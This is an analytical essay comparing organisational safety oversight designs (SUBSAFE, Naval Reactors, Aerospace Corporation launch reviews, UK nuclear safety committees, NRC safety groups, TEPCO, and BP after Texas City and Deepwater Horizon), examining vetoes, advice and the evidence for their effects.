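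When a shipyard finishes a new submarine or a major overhaul, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with representatives of the other two offices attending. Any of the three offices can stop certification until they have resolved a problem. The submarine then goes through sea trials, and the Navy reviews it again before allowing unrestricted operations. NASA's team summarised the rule as "no certification, no submarine" and thought it gave the safety office some protection from budget cuts.

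The programme manager and the safety office were not always fully separate. For new submarines they reported through different chains, but for submarines already in service they reported to the same deputy commander, who also certified submarines after major overhauls. NASA's team believed that the safety office was still independent. One reason may be that it enforced written requirements belonging to a technical authority in another part of the command, so the deputy commander could not relax them alone.

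SUBSAFE closely resembles the arrangement in Aghion and Tirole's footnote, with approval withheld until the evidence is submitted. A safety officer can notice that a test record is missing without knowing more about welding than the shipyard does. The method helps less when nobody has written down what a safe design looks like. The Navy faced this problem with the Virginia class, its first submarines controlled primarily by computer. It had to work out how to certify the software, and a team wrote ten rules for critical functions such as flood control. The overarching principle was that software must never be able to take control of the submarine from its crew.

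### Audits and complacency

Before certification, auditors inspect a sample of the work on each submarine and compare the records with the installed equipment. They also periodically visit shipyards, contractors, engineering offices, the fleet and the command's own headquarters to check procedures and watch work in progress. Specialists from Navy laboratories and shipyards help with these audits, and each organisation must also audit itself.

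The Navy began the audits in 1963 but did not set up the independent safety office until 1985, during a review of whether SUBSAFE's discipline had slipped. The new office's auditors found discrepancies, and several incidents raised doubts about the quality of SUBSAFE work. A group of senior experts then examined the programme and concluded that success had encouraged complacency, that people were starting to treat standards as goals, and that attitudes to some aspects of submarine configuration were lax.

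This decline closely resembles the one that Dulac and colleagues later simulated for NASA's technical authority. The right to refuse certification had not prevented it in the Navy, but the Navy noticed it before any certified submarine sank, partly through the new office's audits.

The Naval Sea Systems Command also struggled to keep enough skilled engineers. By 1998 it was losing about 750 a year to retirement and resignation. It got permission to hire more young engineers than it immediately needed, so that experienced staff could train them. By 2002 it had hired 1,000, for a net gain of 300. Sullivan still told Congress that further staff cuts made him worry about whether the command could properly oversee submarine construction and maintenance.

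### Submarine losses before and after

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. From then until Sullivan testified in October 2003, it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 people aboard. As of his testimony, the Navy had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. Scorpion was not certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause SUBSAFE would not have addressed.

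At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines over those 40 years, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. But the earlier period included two world wars, and most submarines then were diesel-electric, whereas the later fleet became mostly nuclear. The yearly loss rate also isn't adjusted for how many submarines the Navy had or how often they dived.

Even if SUBSAFE caused much of the improvement, the veto was only one part of the programme. At about the same time, the Navy introduced new design requirements, better control of materials and more thorough inspections. It also restricted the depth and manoeuvres of submarines awaiting recertification. Headquarters staff still attend annual training in which they listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Isolating the veto's effect would require a similar group of submarines with the same standards,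 audits and training, but whose programme managers could overrule the other two offices.

The count of lost submarines also doesn't show what the independent safety office contributed, because the Navy lost no certified submarine in the 22 years before it created the office or in the 18 years after.

The Thresher reconstruction is better evidence for the veto. Under SUBSAFE, someone could have refused to let the submarine dive until the shipyard had tested and repaired its joints. This would have addressed the failure the Navy considers most likely, though it might not have saved the crew.

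### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors is responsible for both the engineering and the safety of the Navy's reactors. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded it in 1948, and it handles the reactors from research and design to disposal. Its director holds senior positions in both the Navy and the Department of Energy and serves for eight years. The fleet operates the reactors day to day within limits that Naval Reactors sets.

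In *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*, the director in 2003 told Congress that safety should be "mainstreamed" rather than left to a separate department that tries to impose it on everyone else. His engineers were supposed to work out which solutions were technically acceptable before considering which of them fitted the budget and schedule. When the engineers disagreed, staff presented both sides to him before he decided. He still kept a small section of full-time safety analysts, partly to check that the organisation was not getting used to dangerous conditions.

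By 2003 the Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. This impressive record counts against the idea that safety staff must always be separate from the people doing the engineering. However, a submarine can still be in danger when its reactor is safe. Thresher's reactor apparently shut down when the crew badly needed propulsion, and the Navy does not count this as a reactor accident. Naval Reactors also relies heavily on its director, because the analysts who might tell him he is wrong work for him.

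### The Aerospace Corporation

The Aerospace Corporation has no such authority over the rockets it reviews. The government created it in 1960 to provide technical advice on space systems, and it doesn't make products or compete with industry for government contracts. Ray F. Johnson, then the company's vice president for space launch operations, explained its launch reviews to Congress in *Statement of Mr. Ray F. Johnson* (2003).

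Aerospace's work starts while the Air Force is still deciding what a rocket should do, and continues until after the flight. Its engineers review thousands of components, procedures and test reports. They maintain their own computer models and use them to check the manufacturer's results. Some work at factories and launch sites. After a launch, Aerospace analyses flight data that it has collected and processed independently, and uses what it learns to prepare for the next launch.

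Aerospace staff share offices with the Air Force programmes they advise, but have their own management. This gives them some of the access of an embedded team without putting the programme manager in charge of their careers. They are less independent of the Air Force as a whole. The company operates a research centre sponsored by the Air Force and managed by the Space and Missile Systems Center, whose commander makes the launch decision. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the company was "not subject to any schedule or cost pressures", but this claim seems too strong for an adviser whose main customer wants to launch.

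Before each launch, the company's vice president sends the Space and Missile Systems Center a letter confirming that the rocket is ready. This means that the company has assessed and resolved all known technical problems and considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company's president also receives a briefing from his own staff and another from a separate review team that reports to the commander. At the final readiness review, the commander asks the president whether he agrees to proceed.

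The commander also hears from the manufacturer, the Air Force's programme managers and chief engineer, the launch range and others. He then decides whether to launch, and can go ahead even if Aerospace refuses to endorse the launch.

If an Aerospace engineer objects, the company first looks for data that could settle the question, often by recommending another inspection, test or analysis. Its managers decide the company's final recommendation. When no purely technical solution exists, they tell the Air Force how risky each course of action would be. The rocket's supporters have to show that it is fit to fly, so an engineer with a concern does not have to prove that it will fail. By contrast, when Columbia's engineers asked for photographs of the wing, they had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

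A commander would find it awkward to ignore an unfavourable letter, especially if the rocket then failed, so Aerospace may have something close to a veto in practice. But Johnson gave no example of a commander launching over the company's objection or cancelling a launch because of it. This makes it hard to tell whether commanders defer to Aerospace or the two sides usually settle their differences earlier.

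### Failure rates with and without the review

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board put the failure rate at 2.9% for expendable rockets launched with the Aerospace Corporation's involvement, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. It attributed the Air Force's lower rate to the company's reviews. The figures came from a briefing at a forum the company ran, and the board did not give the number of launches or the years they covered.

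Whether chance could plausibly explain the gap depends heavily on the number of launches. One failure in 35 launches and six in 41 would produce exactly these percentages. With those counts, if the two groups were equally reliable, a gap that large in the Air Force's favour would occur by chance about 8% of the time. With ten times as many launches and the same percentages, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

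The groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to Aerospace's advice. New rockets tend to fail more often than established ones, and the commercial group may have included more new ones. The Air Force also had its own engineers and an additional review team, and it may have been willing to spend more to protect a military satellite than a company would to protect an insured commercial one. Comparing launches of the same rocket model with and without Aerospace's review would be much more informative.

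A later review blamed the Air Force's launch failures of the late 1990s on poor systems engineering, made worse because the government had dismantled much of its oversight too early, particularly its engineering support. Aerospace and the Air Force strengthened the launch reviews, and Johnson reported successes afterwards. He also credited better teamwork between Aerospace, the Air Force and the manufacturers, so the recovery does not isolate the effect of the reviews either.

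The company wrote a letter before every launch, so it had presumably endorsed at least some of the rockets that failed. A veto would not have prevented those failures, because the reviewers had not recognised the danger.

### Advisers who run their own analyses

An adviser with its own models and data can find problems that the operating unit has missed or chosen not to mention. Its objections are also harder to dismiss, because it can present a calculation when a manager asks for proof.

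In the invented example used earlier to compare designs, the independent body with a veto prevented 4.8 harms out of ten. Advisers without a veto would prevent 5.3 if better analysis raised their detection rate from 50% to 70% and they persuaded managers 80% of the time. Reviewers with both better analysis and a veto would prevent about 6.7.

Advice still works only if the decision-maker is willing to listen. An Air Force commander whose rocket explodes loses a satellite that the military needs, so he has a strong reason to listen. An executive who gains much from launching on time and loses little if the launch fails might ignore the same analysis. The case for a veto is stronger when the decision-maker has incentives like the executive's, and also when the requirement is clear and the evidence is easy to check, as with a submarine's pipe joints.

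Independent analysis is expensive. Aerospace had about 2,400 scientists and engineers in 2003, supporting 29 satellite programmes, eight types of booster and 13 parts of the ground system. Around 1,000 were specialists who moved between programmes as needed. Johnson said no single programme or contractor could afford the models and test facilities these specialists used, which is a practical reason to put such advisers in a central body.

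## Nuclear power plants: advice the operator must answer

Every licensed nuclear site in Britain must have a committee that advises the operator on safety. The committee cannot block the operator's decisions, but an operator who intends to reject its advice must tell the regulator and give reasons. This requirement is meant to discourage operators from ignoring the advice, since the committee otherwise depends on them to listen.

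After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the United States required new plants to employ a small group of safety engineers who worked on site and reported to head office, but managers did not have to answer the group's recommendations. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) set up an internal regulator after the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

### Licence Condition 13

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches a standard set of conditions to each British site licence, and Condition 13 covers the nuclear safety committee. The current wording appears in ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*, reissued to its inspectors in March 2026.

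The operator must appoint at least seven committee members, including at least one who is independent of its operations. At least five members, including an independent one, must attend each meeting, so a committee can meet with four insiders and one outsider. ONR does not count people as independent if they benefit from the operator in any way beyond their committee fees, which rules out employees, directors, contractors and consultants. A retired employee may serve, but not as the only independent member.

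ONR must approve the committee's terms of reference before the committee can form, and any later change to them. The operator sends ONR each new member's qualifications and experience, and if ONR objects, that person has to leave. ONR's *Approval of Nuclear Safety Committee Terms of Reference* (2025) deals with a request from Sizewell C Limited, which is building a power station in Suffolk. ONR looked at the wording of the terms, the membership and how the committee had operated until then.

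The matters the operator must refer to the committee include anything the licence conditions require and anything affecting safety that ONR specifies. ONR expects these to include safety cases, the documents that set out the argument that a plant or a change to it is safe. It also wants committees to consider staffing, outsourcing, reorganisations and safety culture. Slow changes in these areas weakened the shuttle programme in the 1990s, and a committee that reviewed only engineering documents would probably miss them.

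Members may give advice only at a properly constituted meeting. This prevents a manager from phoning them one by one until somebody agrees. Staff at the oil company studied by Monteiro and colleagues did something similar when they went from one group of experts to another.

The committee must remain advisory, so ONR inspectors check that its terms of reference do not ask it to agree, endorse or approve anything. It may still advise that a safety case is inadequate and recommend that managers reject it. Senior managers are supposed to make the decisions and answer for them. If the committee had to approve proposals, managers might come to treat its approval as proof that a proposal was safe.

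### From proposal to rejected advice

Suppose an operator wants to modify a reactor's cooling system during a shutdown and restart the reactor before winter. Its engineers write a safety case, and qualified people who did not work on it peer review it. In ONR's view, the committee should have no direct responsibility for independent assessment or peer review.

Another licence condition covers modifications, and ONR expects the operator to have procedures under it for sending the most significant ones to the committee. The committee's secretariat schedules the paper and agrees a timetable with the engineers. Members receive the paper either "for consideration and advice" or only for information. They can raise points about an information paper but give no formal advice on it. An operator in a hurry might be tempted to label a paper as information only, so ONR expects the operator to submit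 the schedule itself to the committee for advice.

At the meeting, members declare any conflicts of interest, hear a short presentation and question the engineers. An internal member who cannot attend may send a deputy, but the deputy does not count towards the five. In this example, the members decide that the tests of a new valve do not support the safety case. They advise the operator to reject the case until the engineers have tested the valve properly. The chair sums up the advice and makes sure the minutes record any disagreement.

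The chair then takes the advice to the board or senior management. Within 14 days of the meeting, the operator must send ONR a full record of the discussion, so the regulator learns about the advice even if managers accept it. If managers accept the advice, the engineers repeat the tests and the restart may be delayed until winter.

If managers intend to reject any part of the advice, they must notify ONR as soon as practicable and explain why. ONR also expects them to record their reasons in the minutes of their own meeting and share them with the committee's chair, who passes them on to the members. The site's annual review includes a summary of the advice and the managers' decision.

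Condition 13 requires the operator to tell ONR "as soon as practicable" when managers intend to reject the committee's advice. ONR may therefore hear in time to act, but the condition sets no fixed deadline and does not require the operator to wait for a reply. Once notified, ONR can question the operator and, if necessary, use legal powers that the committee lacks.

Operators can use a faster procedure for urgent safety proposals, but only after the committee has considered the procedure and ONR has approved it. ONR expects genuinely urgent cases to follow something like an incident on the site. Operators may not use the procedure for commercial convenience, such as to restart before winter. Even in an urgent case, as many members as practicable should give advice, and the committee should consider the matter at a full meeting as soon as possible.

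### How much difference the notice makes

Telling the regulator could change a manager's decision. Suppose the extra valve tests would cause a delay costing £2 million, and the manager thinks skipping them carries a 1% chance of a £100 million loss, or an expected cost of £1 million. A manager who considers only the company's money would reject the advice.

Now suppose that rejecting the advice carries a one-in-three chance that ONR will step in and impose a delay costing £6 million, during which the engineers fix any problem with the valve. The expected cost of rejection rises to about £2.7 million, so following the advice becomes cheaper. On these numbers, the notice changes the decision only if the chance of ONR stepping in is above one in five. A duty to respond may still embarrass a manager or force clearer thinking when the regulator is passive, but much of its effect probably comes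 from the regulator.

ONR reserves the word "advice" for points that could significantly affect nuclear safety, or lead to a breach of the licence conditions, if the operator did not act on them. Managers must notify ONR if they reject advice, but not if they reject lesser points, so they have a reason to keep awkward points from being classed as advice. Committee members who want to stay on good terms with the operator may describe a serious worry as a point for consideration, particularly if most of the committee works for the company. ONR added guidance on what counts as advice in the previous edition of its guide. Its inspectors read the minutes, which should include the lesser points, and may attend meetings as observers.

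It is hard to say whether all this makes plants safer. ONR warns its inspectors that good compliance with Condition 13 does not necessarily mean that the committee is effective. Its guide contains no figures for how often committees give advice, how often operators reject it, or what happens afterwards. A low number of rejections might mean that operators respect their committees, or that committees avoid giving advice that operators would reject. Since the condition is part of the standard licence, there is no obvious group of British sites without committees to use for comparison. A study of a sample of proposals would be more informative if it recorded how often the committee found a serious fault that earlier reviewers had missed, and what managers did about it.

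### Internal regulation

A committee that meets periodically cannot watch daily work. ONR therefore also expects operators to have a permanent function, often called independent oversight or internal regulation, that inspects the site and challenges managers' decisions. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) sets out what inspectors should look for. This guidance does not bind operators as a licence condition does.

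ONR distinguishes challenge from advice. Safety advisers help managers make a decision and may have a stake in the result, whereas challengers question the decision and can require a justification. Challengers should not manage the activity, have an interest in it or have helped develop the idea. ONR thinks the two groups may need to be in separate teams. Separate teams are a practical answer to Woods's worry that people involved in everyday decisions lose their fresh view of them, but the operator has to pay for two sets of experts.

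The internal regulators should report to the most senior nuclear safety director and, through that person, have direct access to the board. They should be able to look at anything that affects nuclear safety, including the boardroom. ONR also says operators should have enough people for the work but does not ask for a separate budget. An operator could follow the recommended reporting line and still let their budget shrink, as happened to some extent with NASA's safety offices. But another licence condition requires the operator to control staffing changes that may affect safety, including changes to the internal regulators.

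Internal regulators have more power before certain significant steps than over work already in progress. If they think a job under way is dangerous, ONR expects them to be able to "advise management that activities should be halted", which is well short of a right to stop it. But ONR also looks for arrangements that give them something close to a veto at hold points, where they must agree before steps such as commissioning new equipment or returning a plant to service.

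The difference makes some sense. Before a restart, the plant is usually in a safer state, and the reviewers can ask for specific evidence. Stopping work halfway through may create new hazards, which the people doing the work may understand better than the reviewers. But the reviewers' power is weakest in an emergency, when going up through management might take too long.

ONR also suggests that managers should have to reply when internal regulators send them a formal letter of concern, and should record their reasons if they choose not to act. An engineer whose warning gets no response often cannot tell whether managers considered it and disagreed or never read it. A written reply at least settles that, and gives the board a record to examine if the concern turns out to be right.

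ONR says confidence in an operator's internal challenge can help it direct its own inspectors elsewhere. This is sensible if the internal regulators are good, since they see much more of the site than ONR's inspectors do. But ONR would learn less from its own inspections at the sites where it trusts the internal regulators most. NASA took a similar risk when it replaced many of its own shuttle inspections with reviews of its contractor's work.

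### Engineers on site after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drew up an action plan that called for a new kind of safety team, the independent safety engineering group. The requirement became item I.B.1.2 of a document called NUREG-0737, and the NRC applied it to plants it licensed after the accident.

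American plants already had two review groups. A group of plant staff examined procedures and proposed changes, and an independent review and audit group covered matters such as rule violations and significant equipment problems. An NRC commissioner asked why plants needed a third group and why it had to be on site. Denton (1980), who directed reactor regulation at the NRC, replied in *Independent Safety Engineering Group (ISEG)* that the third group's work required daily contact with operating staff and continual access to equipment and records. He listed three tasks that he had not assigned to either existing group: assessing the plant staff's performance, judging whether the quality assurance programme worked, and studying operating experience at the plant and others like it.

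The NRC's *Operational Review* (1981) set out criteria for the groups. Each needed at least five full-time engineers with no other duties. They worked at the plant but reported to a senior, technically minded corporate official outside the management chain for power production. A company with several plants could do part of the work centrally and keep a slightly smaller team at each site. At least once a month, each group had to send management a summary of its activities, with advice on the quality and safety of operations.

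This design did well without a veto in the earlier invented example, but only on the assumption that the team would spot most problems and usually persuade managers. The NRC's criteria give some reason to doubt both parts of that assumption. Group members needed an engineering degree and two to four years' experience in their field, including only one or two years in nuclear work. A young engineer with those qualifications might struggle to recognise a subtle problem or to win an argument with a plant manager.

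The engineers could only make recommendations. Under the licence requirements in NRC's *Independent Safety Engineering Group (ISEG)*, one plant's group had to make detailed recommendations on matters such as procedures and equipment. Denton did not want its members to sign off decisions, because this would draw them into the operating organisation. But if they did not sign off decisions, managers could make them before the group had considered them.

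The NRC's criteria also did not require managers to answer the group. In March 1982 an NRC regional office pointed out that the licence requirements for San Onofre 2, a reactor in California, did not even make the group document its work. Thompson (1982), in *Technical Specifications Regarding Safety Engineering Group*, agreed and noted that other new plants had the same gap. Inspectors needed such records to verify that a group was doing its job. Thompson, who headed the NRC's human factors division, proposed that each group keep records and send them monthly to the corporate official. The records would have shown head office and inspectors what each group had been doing, but the plant's managers would still not have had to answer the group.

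### Missing evidence and looser rules

Evaluations of whether these groups made plants safer are hard to find. The NRC did estimate the value of a broader package of management and staffing improvements, described in its *Task I.B*. Its consultants assumed that a quarter of plants would gain nothing because they were already well run, half would see 10% fewer human errors, and the remaining quarter would see 20% fewer, for an average reduction of 10%. From this, the NRC calculated that the package would prevent about five core melts per million reactor-years at one representative plant and about two at another of a different type.

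These were assumptions about wider reforms, so they are not evidence about the safety groups, but they show why accident counts are of little use here. Applying the two figures to the 142 reactors of both types that the NRC considered, over the 26 years it expected them to keep running, gives about 0.015 core melts prevented. Even if the estimate was exactly right, the most likely number of core melts avoided nationwide was zero.

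Researchers would have to study more common events, such as unplanned shutdowns, repeated maintenance errors or failures of backup equipment. They could compare new plants that had a safety engineering group with older ones that did not. The comparison would be imperfect, because newer plants differed in design and their staff were still learning to run them, but it might reveal a large effect. A simpler study could count how many of the groups' recommendations managers adopted.

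The NRC relaxed its control over the groups without settling the question. By 1986 it was moving from detailed rules about how operators should organise themselves towards judging them by performance. The industry had meanwhile formed its own committee on management problems, and NRC staff ended their work on several longer-term management proposals without introducing new requirements.

The change to the safety groups came later and was mostly administrative. Until then, their details were in each plant's technical specifications, which are part of the licence, so an operator had to apply for a licence amendment to change them, even after a routine reorganisation. In *Relocation of Technical Specification Administrative Controls Related to Quality Assurance* (1995), the NRC told operators that they could move the requirement into their quality assurance plans. It mentioned flexibility for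 operators and less paperwork for both sides, but did not discuss whether the groups had been useful.

The move did not abolish the groups. The NRC expected an operator's quality assurance plan to describe their functions in about as much detail as before. Under the rules at the time, operators still needed NRC approval to reduce a commitment in the plan, but they could now make other changes without amending their licences. The NRC was considering a petition about which changes to these plans should need its approval.

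Some operators asked for different arrangements. One asked, in *Application for amends to licenses NPF-76 & NPF-80*, which the NRC released from its archive in 2020, to move all details of its group into the plant's safety analysis report. Another asked, in *Application for amends to Licenses NPF-68 & NPF-81*, to let two group members serve without a degree if they held, or had held, a senior reactor operator's licence. Such members would know how the plant really ran, which might help them detect problems, but they might also be more forgiving of habits they had shared.

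### TEPCO's oversight office

TEPCO ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down after the tsunami of March 2011. Its reform plan two years later included an "Internal Regulatory Organization", which became the Nuclear Safety Oversight Office, among measures to strengthen the oversight and support of management. TEPCO's *Nuclear Safety Reform Plan Progress Report* (2013) lists improving the oversight of top management as the second reform. TEPCO treated senior management as part of the problem, so it evidently wanted more than another team of plant inspectors.

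TEPCO has since published the office's monitoring results in its progress reports, alongside self-assessments by the nuclear division and opinions from communities near its plants. Publication may put some pressure on managers, because local residents and journalists can ask them what they did about a finding. The pressure is probably weaker than that from a notice to ONR, whose staff have the expertise to judge a manager's excuse and the power to act.

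TEPCO's accident record is little help in judging the office's effect, because the company ran no reactors for more than a decade after March 2012. The better test is how quickly managers responded to individual findings, which recommendations they refused, and whether the same problems came back.

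## BP: from advisers in the business units to a central function that can intervene

BP reorganised its safety staff after an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005 and the blowout of a well in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Before the explosion, its process safety specialists mostly advised the managers of individual plants. After the blowout, BP put specialists in its operating units who reported to a separate head of safety and had authority to intervene.

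Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and releases of dangerous materials. It depends on things like sound pipes, working alarms and people who understand the plant. Personal safety covers falls, vehicle accidents and other hazards that usually hurt one worker at a time. A refinery can do well on personal safety and badly on process safety, but BP's executives judged Texas City mainly by its injury rate.

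### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at Texas City overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack that had never had a flare to burn it off. The vapour exploded, probably ignited by an idling vehicle, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The most detailed account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

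All the dead were in or near temporary trailers close to the unit, and most had no need to be there during a restart. Texas City's rules required managers to complete a safety review before starting the unit and sign that everyone who was not needed had left the area. They did neither, and they started the unit knowing that several instruments and a valve on the tower were faulty.

The refinery had a hold point in its written procedures but, unlike the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, no separate office that checked for the signature. The people who wanted to start the unit could skip the check themselves.

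The liquid had also risen beyond the range of the instrument that measured it in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look at the computer records that showed it.

### Where the process safety specialists sat

The Texas City refinery belonged to Amoco until BP and Amoco merged in 1999. Amoco had a corporate process safety group that issued detailed standards and reported to a senior vice president. BP dismantled this structure and gave most of the work to its business units, which saved money. Voluntary committees, in which refinery staff shared good practice, replaced the corporate group.

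BP's head office still set safety expectations and audited the units, but each unit's leader decided how to meet those expectations. The leader's own performance contract was weighted mostly towards financial results and cutting costs.

The refinery's own process safety group had a manager and four coordinators. They led hazard studies and oversaw the review of 1,500 to 2,000 changes to the plant each year, at least 300 per person. From 2001 to 2004 they belonged to a shared department serving several BP sites and did not report to the head of the refinery. They later moved into the refinery's health, safety, security and environment department. In the opinion piece *Texas City refinery explosion*, the forensic engineer Brady argues that these reporting lines kept the company from seeing process safety risk, because the process safety manager had no direct line to the head of the refinery.

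The bonus scheme made matters worse. It gave cost leadership a weight of 50% and safety 10%. In 2003 and 2004 its only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, which leaves out deaths. The process safety group tracked other measures, such as the share of safety actions completed on time, but none of them affected anyone's bonus after 2003. On-time completion fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the process safety manager linked the fall to dropping this measure from the bonus formula. Tight budgets may also have contributed.

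The specialists had little chance to question those budgets. In 1999 BP told its refineries to cut their cash costs by 25%. Texas City came close, partly by cutting maintenance, inspection staff, training and fire drills. The refinery had a procedure for reviewing the safety of a change to a pipe or a valve, through which engineers could object. It did not formally review the safety of the cost cuts, so engineers had no comparable way to object to them.

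### Warnings that reached the executives

In 2002, the new director of BP's Houston-area sites ordered a study of the Texas City refinery, which he thought was "in complete decline". The study counted more than 80 hydrocarbon leaks in 2000 and 2001, warned of a major accident and recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance. Executives in London received it. A few months later, the head of refining told business units that refining was in financial "crisis mode", and managers at the refinery made further cuts.

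BP's central audits found much the same. In 2003 auditors described the refinery's equipment as poor and complained of a "checkbook mentality", meaning that managers spent whatever the budget allowed instead of what the risks required. The site's leader was disappointed because many of the findings had come up before. In March 2004 internal auditors in London reviewed 35 such audits from across BP. They found weak leadership or accountability in 28 business units, and also found that units did not understand or address their major hazards. The executive in charge of refining and marketing responded by telling units to concentrate on vehicle safety and the control of day-to-day work.

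That same month, a pipe burst at Texas City and caused a $30 million fire. An inspector had recommended examining the piping in 2003, but nobody did. Workers later found that a section was thinning, but the refinery restarted the unit without repairing it. In August the process safety manager told plant managers that Texas City accounted for more than 90% of BP's refining losses from process safety failures so far that year.

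Leaks and similar releases at the Texas City refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, yet in July 2004 the site reported its best injury rate ever. BP's vice president for refining safety later told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at the refinery but held back because injury rates had improved. Executives also raised the site's bonuses after a year in which three workers died. On 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, the refinery's own safety plan warned that someone would probably be killed there in the next 12 to 18 months.

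Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said that BP's executives and directors "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits and information about process safety (Claims Journal, 2007). Both failures seem to have happened, but at different levels. Refining executives got plenty of warnings and did too little about them. Higher up, information disappeared as staff combined reports from many sites into one. The refining and marketing business's 2004 summary for BP's chief executive praised real progress on safety and omitted the three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City.

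An independent engineer with a veto could probably have prevented this startup by asking for the signed review or for repairs to the instruments. The veto would have done less to improve the refinery's condition. In late 2004 BP's refining leaders asked for another 25% budget cut, and the site's leader argued that this was too deep and got less than half of the money restored. Someone who could stop unsafe work but had no say over budgets would have had to shut down worn equipment one piece at a time, over the objections of managers who lacked the money to fix it.

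### The Baker panel

On the Chemical Safety Board's recommendation, BP appointed an outside panel in October 2005, chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker. Its 11 members included Admiral Bowman, who had run Naval Reactors, and Nancy Leveson, whose team had simulated NASA's technical authority. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) examined all five of BP's American refineries and found serious weaknesses at each.

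The panel counted seven functions and positions outside line management that had some connection with process safety in refining, and called them "a number of weak process safety voices". Many of the people in these roles seemed very capable, but they took little part in important decisions. Three executives apparently made the most important ones, and all three were also responsible for budgets and output. The panel wanted a senior process safety leader to take part in those decisions regularly.

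The panel's ten recommendations left line managers accountable for process safety. They included more support for those managers, better audits and an outside monitor for five years, according to Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices* (2007). Safety advisers would have better access to senior decision-makers, but an executive could still go ahead over the process safety leader's objection.

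The Baker panel drew more cautious conclusions about spending than the Chemical Safety Board's investigators, who found that budget cuts had damaged training, staffing and equipment at Texas City. The panel could not tell whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety money to save costs, though it thought BP had not always provided enough. These findings are compatible, because a company can underfund a refinery without anyone deciding to, if each year's cut looks bearable and there is no explosion that year.

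The panel also looked at BP's confidential hotline. Staff at the five refineries used it to report two process safety concerns in 2005 and four in the first nine months of 2006. Most hourly workers interviewed had never heard of it, and others doubted that it was anonymous. Some workers at Texas City and Toledo feared trouble if they reported problems to their managers, so they needed an independent route that they could trust.

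### Deepwater Horizon

BP said in January 2007 that it would carry out the panel's recommendations, as Reliable Plant reported. By then BP had set up a central Safety and Operations function. But the panel's remit covered only US refineries, and a different part of BP, Exploration and Production, drilled its wells.

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean. The explosion and fire killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. Earlier that day, BP's supervisors and the rig's crew had accepted the result of a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed.

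Central audits were poorly suited to catching a mistake like this. BP's auditors had visited exploration and production businesses as well as refineries since at least 2003, but audits are occasional and mostly examine whether a site has the right systems and follows them. A drilling team makes many of its riskiest decisions over a few days or hours, and each depends on the condition of the particular well. Only someone involved at the time can tell the team that it has misread a pressure test, whereas an auditor who visits six months earlier can only check whether it has a procedure for such tests.

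The drilling engineers were involved, but their position was weak. Monteiro and colleagues cite a 2012 book on the blowout by Andrew Hopkins, who co-wrote their oil company study. Hopkins described BP as among the most decentralised of the large oil companies, a set of regional businesses only loosely tied to London. Engineers answered to line managers, who immediately weighed any improvement an engineer proposed against production and cost. At Naval Reactors, by contrast, engineers were supposed to consider the budget last.

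BP had also cut more than 4,000 jobs under its chief executive, Tony Hayward. ProPublica's *The Questions BP Didn't Answer* (2010) asked how the company could improve safety and maintenance after those cuts. The question does not establish that the cuts contributed to the blowout, but investigators had asked a very similar one about Texas City.

### The Safety and Operational Risk function

In September 2010 BP's incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, announced a new function called Safety and Operational Risk. According to EHS Today's *BP Creates New Safety and Risk Division*, it would have authority to intervene in all aspects of BP's technical activities, ensure that all operations followed common standards, and audit their compliance. Its own experts would work inside operating units, including refineries and exploration projects, and its head, Mark Bly, would report directly to Dudley.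 NASA had similarly placed specialists in its programmes, while people outside those programmes handled their pay and appraisal.

BP had also appointed a safety chief after Texas City. A spokesman said Bly would have a stronger role than his predecessors because his representatives in each business unit could step in if work fell below BP's standards, according to Claims Journal's *BP to Restructure, Create New Safety Unit* (2010). BP also said it was reviewing the incentives that critics blamed for encouraging managers to put profit ahead of safety. It split its exploration and production business into three units, partly to build up technical expertise. The safety function was fully operational by June 2011, according to PropertyCasualty360's *BP's massive new safety program now operational* (2011).

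This design addressed several of the failures at Texas City. A specialist in the refinery could have seen that nobody had done the safety review and insisted on it without the risk of upsetting a boss who wanted the unit running. A separate reporting line would also have let bad news reach the chief executive without passing through the staff who merged each site's report into a summary.

The value of the power to intervene depends on what it allows. It could mean stopping a job until someone repairs the instruments, or raising the matter with a more senior manager while the job continues. A specialist who stops work may face a unit manager who knows the equipment better and whose rig costs a lot of money every day. The specialist would then need the kind of technical backing that NASA's safety staff lacked during Columbia's last flight.

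Another difficulty is that the new function both helped units meet common standards and audited whether they had met them. Auditors who found a problem in a unit might also be criticising their own colleagues who worked there. Britain's nuclear regulator suggests, for much the same reason, that advisers and challengers may need separate teams. Bly's background created a similar tension. He had led BP's investigation of the blowout, so he probably knew the failures well, but Oil & Gas Journal's *BP sets up safety division, restructures upstream* noted that he had also been head of the existing Safety and Operations function.

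### Judging the function by leaks

A fall in serious leaks and fires after 2010 would be weak evidence that the central function worked, because BP changed so much else in those years. For example, it sold the Texas City refinery in 2013. If a company has five refineries with 100 serious leaks a year between them and sells two that account for 50, its total halves even though none of its plants has become safer. Dividing the count by hours worked or barrels refined helps, but the resulting rate still falls when the company sells its worst plants.

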